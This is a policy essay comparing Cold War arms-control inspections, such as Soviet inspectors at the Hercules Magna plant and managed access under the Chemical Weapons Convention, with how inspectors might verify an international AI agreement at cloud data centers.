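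Hercules still made rocket motors at the plant, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles went in and out each week. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon had just created to carry out the treaty, and the company together put up a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. Any vehicle that could carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

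The first 22 inspectors arrived in Utah on July 2, 1988 and waited until after Independence Day to start work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The treaty allowed up to 30 at a time. They later moved into a housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The American side built it for $1.6 million, and the Soviet side paid for it.

The inspectors changed every few weeks or months, and after 1991 they were Russian. The last left in May 2001, nearly 13 years after the first arrived, because the treaty's time limit had run out. By then another company, Alliant Techsystems, owned the plant.

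#### What the inspectors could check

The inspectors could never go inside the plant, according to the Deseret News. They patrolled the fence and watched what came out. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, sets out how they dealt with vehicles leaving by the main road:

1. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the exit, the American side declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big as the banned kind.
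2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to carry a banned missile or stage, it drove on.
3. If it was big enough but supposedly carried no such missile or stage, they could look for large containers or covered objects inside.
4. If they found one, the American side had to show that it was not, and did not contain, a banned missile or stage.
5. If the American side had declared a missile or stage of that size, the inspectors could measure its container. Up to eight times a year, they could also look at the missile or stage inside.

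The relevant size at Magna was that of the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rule was objective enough that a Soviet officer and an American escort could settle most questions with a tape measure.

#### How the plant protected its other work

The inspectors stayed outside, which was the best protection for Hercules' other work. They had no right to see machinery, rocket fuel recipes or motors too small to matter under the treaty. Hercules and the inspection agency trained all employees and senior managers on the treaty and security. American escorts accompanied the inspectors and checked their measurements.

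The United States could reject a proposed inspector within 20 days of receiving the name. It could examine inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors needed permission to travel for leisure and had to stay within 50 kilometers of the site. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had worried about the other defense companies within that distance and predicted that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents.

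If an inspector spied, the United States could expel them but generally couldn't prosecute, because inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats. The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission. This kept their findings from the press but didn't stop them from sharing information about Hercules with Moscow.

The arrangement seems to have worked well. An American spokesperson told the Deseret News in 2001 that it showed adversaries could cooperate in this way. The spokesperson worked for the agency that ran it and may have been inclined to praise it, but both sides kept it going through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

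Hercules' attitude is harder to judge. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American effort, praised the company for its "cooperation". According to the history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, that cooperation came after a difficult start, so Hercules may not have welcomed the inspections at first. As a defense contractor, it also had strong reasons not to obstruct a treaty that its main customer had signed.

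### How the Pentagon prepares contractors

In 1990, the Pentagon set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to help military sites and defense contractors prepare for foreign inspectors. Its members have included the Energy and Commerce departments, the CIA and the FBI. The program runs workshops, assesses a site's security and sends people to help. It teaches a facility's managers what a treaty lets inspectors see, what the facility may withhold and what the American escorts will do.

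The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.10* (2009) assigned the Pentagon's acquisition chief to give participants guidance on complying with treaties, and the training academy of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, to teach security measures for arms control inspections. The academy had to coordinate with the office for special access programs, so the Pentagon evidently expected that foreign inspectors might get close to some of its most secret work.

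Experience with DCSA's reviews would only partly prepare a hyperscaler for foreign inspections. DCSA reviewers have clearances and expect to see everything relevant. The company's security staff who handle those reviews would have to show a foreign inspector only enough to settle a question.

The government also provides escorts during inspections. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate accompanies OPCW inspectors at the military's declared chemical sites, and the Commerce Department does the same at most private plants.

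### Managed access step by step

The technique these programs teach is managed access, which lets inspectors check for a violation without learning a site's unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it in challenge inspections, which one country can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Such an inspection can reach any site, declared or not, and in outline the process goes like this:

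1. The host briefs the inspectors and points out the sensitive areas. The two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors will have to each.
2. Before the inspectors enter, staff put away sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers.
3. The host may limit chemical tests so that they reveal only whether a listed chemical is present, which hides the rest of a commercial recipe.
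4. If a building is too sensitive to show in full, the inspectors choose a certain number of rooms and see only those.
5. In exceptional cases, a single inspector goes in and the rest of the team waits outside.
6. For anything the inspectors cannot fully see, the host must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation.

Governments have apparently never used a challenge inspection, so experience with the full procedure comes from practice runs. Milder versions are common in routine visits. Step 4 of the Magna procedure, in which the American side had to explain a covered object, takes the same approach. For another type of INF inspection, the protocol suggests lifting part of the cover, or weighing or measuring what is underneath.

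Letting inspectors choose the rooms works well for detecting large violations but poorly for small ones. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and the inspectors may enter any 10. If the forbidden work occupies one room, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If it occupies 20 rooms, the chance rises to about 90%. Moving the work to different rooms beforehand doesn't improve the host's odds, as long as the host doesn't know which rooms the inspectors will choose and can't empty them before the inspectors enter.

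The sixth step keeps hosts from using managed access as a reason to refuse inspectors. But a reasonable effort can still fail, and a host protecting a real secret may give the same excuse as one hiding a violation. Inspectors can then report only that they couldn't resolve the question, and their governments have to decide how to interpret that.

### The national security exclusion

For some sites, the United States has avoided the problem by keeping inspectors out altogether. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. As a recognized nuclear power, the United States didn't have to accept these inspections, but it offered to, partly to reassure countries that had to. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the IAEA can inspect U.S. nuclear facilities, except those associated with activities of direct national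 security significance.

The American government decides which facilities fall under the exception. It gives the IAEA a list of the rest, and the agency chooses which to inspect, in practice only a few. A later agreement, in force since 2009, gave the agency broader rights to information and visits, but the United States kept the exception and extended it to locations and information connected with the excluded activities. The government can still use managed access at the sites the IAEA visits.

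If an AI agreement had the same exception, international inspectors almost certainly could not enter Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. Those regions are where hyperscalers have gained their experience with classified inspections.

The exception does relatively little harm in the American nuclear case because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA isn't trying to prove that it has none. An AI agreement that limited the United States and China would have to cover both countries' most capable systems. With the same exception, either country could move forbidden work into a data center it had declared vital to national security. Each government might insist on an exception for itself and distrust the other's.

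The INF Treaty shows that the United States will sometimes give up such an exception. Hercules' plant made parts for nuclear missiles, yet Soviet inspectors were stationed at its gate. The United States accepted them because it wanted its own inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the two sides negotiated nearly every detail in parallel. The two countries' inspectors moved into permanent housing within about two weeks of each other.

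### Who consented and who did the work

In the treaty cases, governments decided to admit foreign inspectors. The United States agreed to the INF inspections, the Soviet Union picked the plant, and Hercules fenced its site and trained its staff. The American government also did much of the security work by vetting the inspectors' names, examining their equipment and supplying escorts. Chemical companies are in a similar position, although they can make the government get a warrant.

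Magna is good evidence that a private company can keep working with a hostile power's officers at its gate, but poor evidence that the company would have invited them. Whether AWS would admit inspectors under an AI treaty probably depends less on the company's attitude than on whether Congress would pass a law and whether the government would provide escorts. The company's attitude would still matter during treaty negotiations, when its lobbyists could weaken or block the law.

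AWS and Google chose to sell clouds to the Australian and British governments. Those cases show willingness to admit foreign officials, but those governments were friendly and paying. No company in any of the cases voluntarily admitted an unfriendly inspector.

### How far a data center resembles a missile plant

Like the Magna plant, a large data center has a fence, guards and few gates, and it can keep running while inspectors watch from outside. Once it is full of equipment, it probably needs fewer truck deliveries than a rocket factory. Inspectors at the gate could count the racks of AI chips going in and out, much as the Soviet team measured motors.

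But the Soviet team was looking for an object nearly four meters long that had to leave by road. Someone can send an AI model out over a fiber-optic cable or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, and a company can use it without moving it. An inspector at the gate who knows exactly how many chips are inside still doesn't know whether they are training a forbidden model or running a shopping website.

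Inspections that look inside an object take longer to arrange, even when the object is simple. At Votkinsk, the United States needed an X-ray machine to tell a banned missile from a permitted one of similar size. American inspectors were working there by July 1988, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the machine was not ready until January 1990, after long technical talks, and that its first use caused a serious dispute. It is much harder to agree on a method for determining what thousands of chips are doing than on an X-ray image of a missile stage.

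Managed access also fits a data center badly in one respect, because the computers are what inspectors come to check. At a chemical plant, staff can log off the computers because the inspectors are there to see tanks and pipes. Covering a rack in a data center would hide the hardware's layout, which may be a trade secret, but it wouldn't help inspectors establish what the machine was computing. Choosing rooms at random would work better, since training a very large model can take up much of a building.

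The companies' incentives also differ. Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors before the treaty was signed. The inspectors were checking for a product it no longer sold, so an honest company had little to lose from their measurements. An AI company would be letting inspectors examine the work it expects to earn the most from.

Much of what needed protecting at a missile plant belonged to the US government, which agreed to the inspections and could decide how much risk to take with its own secrets. A commercial cloud data center, by contrast, may hold the files of thousands of customers, including hospitals, banks, foreign governments and rival AI companies. Washington can pass a law requiring the cloud provider to admit inspectors, but it can't consent on behalf of a German bank, and some customers might move their data to a country outside the agreement.

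How serious this is depends on what the inspectors want to see. They can count chips and read power meters without opening customers' files, but to find out what the chips are computing, they will eventually need to examine a customer's work.

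## What inspectors under an AI agreement would need from data centers

Most proposals for an AI agreement would limit or monitor the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. Inspectors would have to find out where those chips are and what they are computing. A large cloud company that hosts classified work has a lot of practice at what inspectors would need to locate the chips, but very little at what they would need to check the computations.

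Four papers describe the inspectors' work in some detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "layers" of checking: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could use each of dozens of methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban large training runs. Scher also worked on the treaty, so it is not fully independent of the 2024 paper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield) sketches an agency modeled on the International Atomic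 Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Proposal | Data centers covered | Inspectors | Main work on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Those with thousands of AI chips | Another government or a third party | Check sealed equipment and sensors, rerun samples of the work, interview staff |
| Scher and Thiergart | Declared AI data centers, possibly including fairly small ones | International inspectors | Count chips, install cameras, watch the gates |
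| MIRI's draft treaty | Any with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Americans, Chinese and a joint technical body | Monitor continuously and approve training runs |
| Belfield | Only the largest | An international agency, probably of US allies without China | Check random chips or racks for tampering |

The proposals differ widely in how many buildings inspectors could enter. MIRI's draft sets its threshold at sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hyperscaler would have to admit inspectors almost everywhere it keeps AI chips. Belfield's plan might require it to open only a few sites.

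### Counting chips and checking buildings

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin the simplest inspections within about a year, without any new technology, if they could agree on access. The inspections would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares its data centers and lists the chips in each one.
2. Inspectors visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there.
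3. They install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to catch anyone removing, adding or altering them.
4. They and the host jointly watch what goes in and out of the gates.
5. They compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should need.

Inspectors could check the number of chips a company declares against its power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 50,000 should draw about 65. If a company declares 50,000 and the meter reads 78 megawatts, it could be hiding 10,000 chips, but the extra power could also be going to ordinary servers or to older chips that use more electricity. The check works best in a building that holds only one kind of AI chip and no other servers, which is rare among cloud data centers.

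MIRI's draft adds strict record-keeping rules. Each country would have 120 days to register its chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Classified hosting is good preparation for this record-keeping, since DCSA may already follow a failed disk from the rack to the shredder. The two weeks' notice could be more of a burden for a company that constantly moves equipment between buildings.

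Belfield would ask much less of companies. Inspectors would mostly rely on remote monitoring, and would visit to check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring. As with randomly chosen rooms, a small sample can catch a large violation, and a large training run would involve many chips. If a company has altered 50 of its 1,000 racks, inspectors who check 60 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered rack.

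Inspectors may also want to check whether a data center has rooms that aren't on its plans. Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities, including by visiting them during construction. Intelligence agencies already approve the construction of SCIFs, so the hyperscalers have some experience with officials inspecting how their facilities are built. But Baker and colleagues treat design checks and cameras only as supplements, because they think these methods either cover too little or are too easy to get around, even when done well.

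### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors can most easily rule out forbidden training if the chips are off, and a camera can show that they are unplugged. MIRI's draft would require chips to be off wherever inspectors had no reliable way to check how a company was using them.

If the chips have to keep running, inspectors can restrict the cables instead. Chips training a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, far more than they need to exchange when running a finished model for users. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The group could still generate text for customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the model or its code, so a cloud company might find this one of the easier requests to accept. However,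 the company couldn't use those chips for other large jobs, even ones the agreement allowed.

If a treaty permitted only certain kinds of training, inspectors would also have to confirm what a company ran. Baker and colleagues describe one method, in which the company keeps detailed records of its work and inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments. If the results roughly match, the records are probably true. A company might still be able to fake records of work it never did, and researchers haven't fully worked out how to detect that.

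Rerunning the work also means putting the company's model and data on a computer that the inspectors trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster." The inspectors supply the machines and guard them against tampering. The company controls the room around them, searches people as they leave and limits how much information gets out. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. A SCIF has similar features, but there the company and the government guard the same secrets from everyone else, while the company and the inspectors in a trusted cluster also guard against each other.

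Another method is to attach devices to the cables to record the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that one such device could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. It also can't read encrypted data without the key. This is a serious problem for a cloud provider, because its customers may hold the keys and it may not know what they are running.

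Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around both the chip-based and the sensor-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting people at Microsoft, so many people would be able to reveal a secret project of that size. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may know about a project.

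DCSA's private interviews are also useful practice for inspections under an AI agreement. But an American engineer who would tell a DCSA official about a badly run server room might say nothing to a Chinese inspector. Under MIRI's draft, the researcher's own government could supervise the interview, which would protect against misconduct by the interviewers but might discourage whistleblowers.

The draft's strictest requirements apply to new training runs. A company would have to disclose all its training code and data before starting any run above a fairly low compute threshold, about what 16 H100s can do in a week. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A DCSA reviewer has no comparable power over a company's commercial products. The inspectors couldn't take away any data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read.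 Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do such checks, since operators could wipe their memory afterward.

### What classified work prepares a company for

| Inspectors' task | Existing practice | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the server rooms | Escorts, badges and vetted visitors | Visitors whom no American agency has cleared, some from rival countries |
| Match chips to a register | Tracking disks and other equipment | Showing an international body the inventory of a commercial business |
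| Check cameras and seals | Guarded rooms, locks and access logs | Equipment that belongs to the inspectors |
| Look for hidden rooms | Government approval of secure rooms | Giving outsiders the plans of commercial buildings |
| Interview staff | Private interviews with DCSA | Interviewers from a government the staff may fear |
| Establish what the chips are computing | Very little | Almost everything |

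A company with this experience could probably host a chip count without much trouble, but AI inspections would involve far more distrust. A Chinese inspector reading a door log would have to consider whether the company and the American government had forged it together, which a DCSA reviewer has little reason to suspect. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even if the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and its customer were all helping a government to cheat. Inspectors might therefore give almost no weight to a log from an American security officer, even if it were honest.

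The company would be just as suspicious of the inspectors' equipment. A sensor that measures electricity use could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Google already has a team that examines selected hardware for weaknesses, so the hyperscalers have some of the right skills. The number of devices could be a bigger problem, since precise measurements might require one for every AI chip, or millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper, but it would make cheating easier.

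### Looking for undeclared data centers

Inspecting declared sites, however carefully, reveals nothing about secret ones. Satellites can spot large buildings and their waste heat, and governments can look for unexplained electricity use. But an AI data center looks much like any other from the outside, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A government could also generate its own power for a secret site. The reactors on some aircraft carriers would produce enough for about 100,000 H100s.

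Scher and Thiergart would prefer to track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and look for any that never arrive at a declared site. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to track. AWS, Microsoft and Google would have to account for past purchases as well as show inspectors what is in their buildings now.

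If someone reports a secret site, inspectors may need to get in quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the host country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. In the meantime, officials from another country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year and would have to approve each team's members.

The 24-hour limit shouldn't surprise a company used to DCSA, which can arrive with less warning. The main weakness is that the draft's executive council would have to approve an inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion without revealing what was in the building.

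### Data centers that run military models

A government would be most likely to refuse inspectors where the chips do military work. The hyperscalers are already bringing advanced AI into such places. Google has brought in its Gemini models, and AWS plans 1.3 gigawatts of government AI capacity, some of it classified. If the United States insisted on a national security exclusion like the one in its nuclear agreement, inspectors couldn't enter the classified part.

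Even a small exempt site could undermine the agreement. At the power use that Scher and Thiergart estimate, 1.3 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. If just 1% of that capacity were exempt behind an air gap, that would be about 10,000 chips. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. If the work divided up efficiently, 10,000 H100s could reach it in about 28 hours, and newer chips would take less time.

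MIRI's draft is meant to avoid exempting sensitive sites completely. These sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, but someone would still have to verify that no forbidden work was happening there. The draft acknowledges that other countries might see this special treatment as unfair. Militaries might also reject it, because even a power meter, though less intrusive than a Chinese inspector in the server room, could reveal when the Pentagon was using its computers more than usual.

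#### Building military and civilian computing apart

One way to limit the problem is to build AI data centers well away from sensitive military sites and keep military work out of them. Inspectors could then have broad access to the civilian buildings without coming near military secrets. Under a narrower rule in MIRI's draft, countries would try to keep AI chips out of buildings with unrelated computers. The draft cites as a precedent the 1991 START I treaty, which banned keeping long-range nuclear missiles at space-launch sites because they would have been harder to monitor there.

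The hyperscalers have already done part of this by keeping their classified regions on separate equipment, though not necessarily on separate campuses. If a classified building shared a fence, a substation or a loading dock with a commercial one, inspectors at the gate could learn something about both.

Moving either the military or the commercial chips out of a mixed building would be expensive, because the company would need more land and power, and probably a second set of guards and technicians. It would also lose some of its flexibility to assign spare chips to whichever customer needs them, subject to the security rules. Military chips might sit idle while commercial customers waited, or the reverse.

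Separation also reveals to a rival which buildings are military. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could target declared locations, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The two governments may have thought satellites would find the bases anyway, whereas a medium-sized data center is easier to overlook.

The biggest drawback of separating military from civilian data centers is that the military side goes unchecked. A government could let inspectors into every civilian data center, then copy a finished model onto a drive, carry it across the air gap to a military site and train it further there. MIRI's draft would ban further training that uses more than 10²³ operations, which 10,000 H100s could complete in about three hours. Separation would still help if the agreement also capped the number of exempt chips and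 inspectors could count the chips entering the military sites. But the cap would have to be very low to prevent a training run of that size.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

American companies may have to admit AI inspectors from their own government before they admit any under an AI agreement. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

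That would be much closer to an AI inspection than anything DCSA does, because the evaluators would examine the AI itself. They would also presumably be present far more often than a reviewer who comes every two or three years. Other American industries already have inspectors present that often. MIRI's draft notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that a slaughterhouse can't operate without a government inspector on site.

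But the evaluators would still work for the company's own government, and might spend little time in data centers. AI developers often rent their chips from a cloud provider, so an evaluator could read the training code in the developer's office and never see the machines. A treaty inspector might count every chip at the data center but have no access to that code. Google both develops models and runs data centers, so it could receive both kinds of visit.

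Belfield expects domestic oversight to come first and international inspections to follow much later, if at all. The IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to agree on its standard inspection terms. Belfield would also require companies to accept oversight before they could build up large numbers of advanced chips. A hyperscaler could hardly stay in the AI business without those chips, so it would have an even stronger reason to cooperate than it has with the Pentagon. Its cooperation would therefore be weak evidence that it welcomed the inspectors.

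The proposals companies make while a law can still be changed are more revealing. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposed AI law, and argued that it could create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. That is one critic's reading, and the dispute was about regulation in general rather than access to data centers. But Anthropic has long presented itself as a supporter of tough AI rules, so a company's general support for oversight may not extend to the details of a bill.
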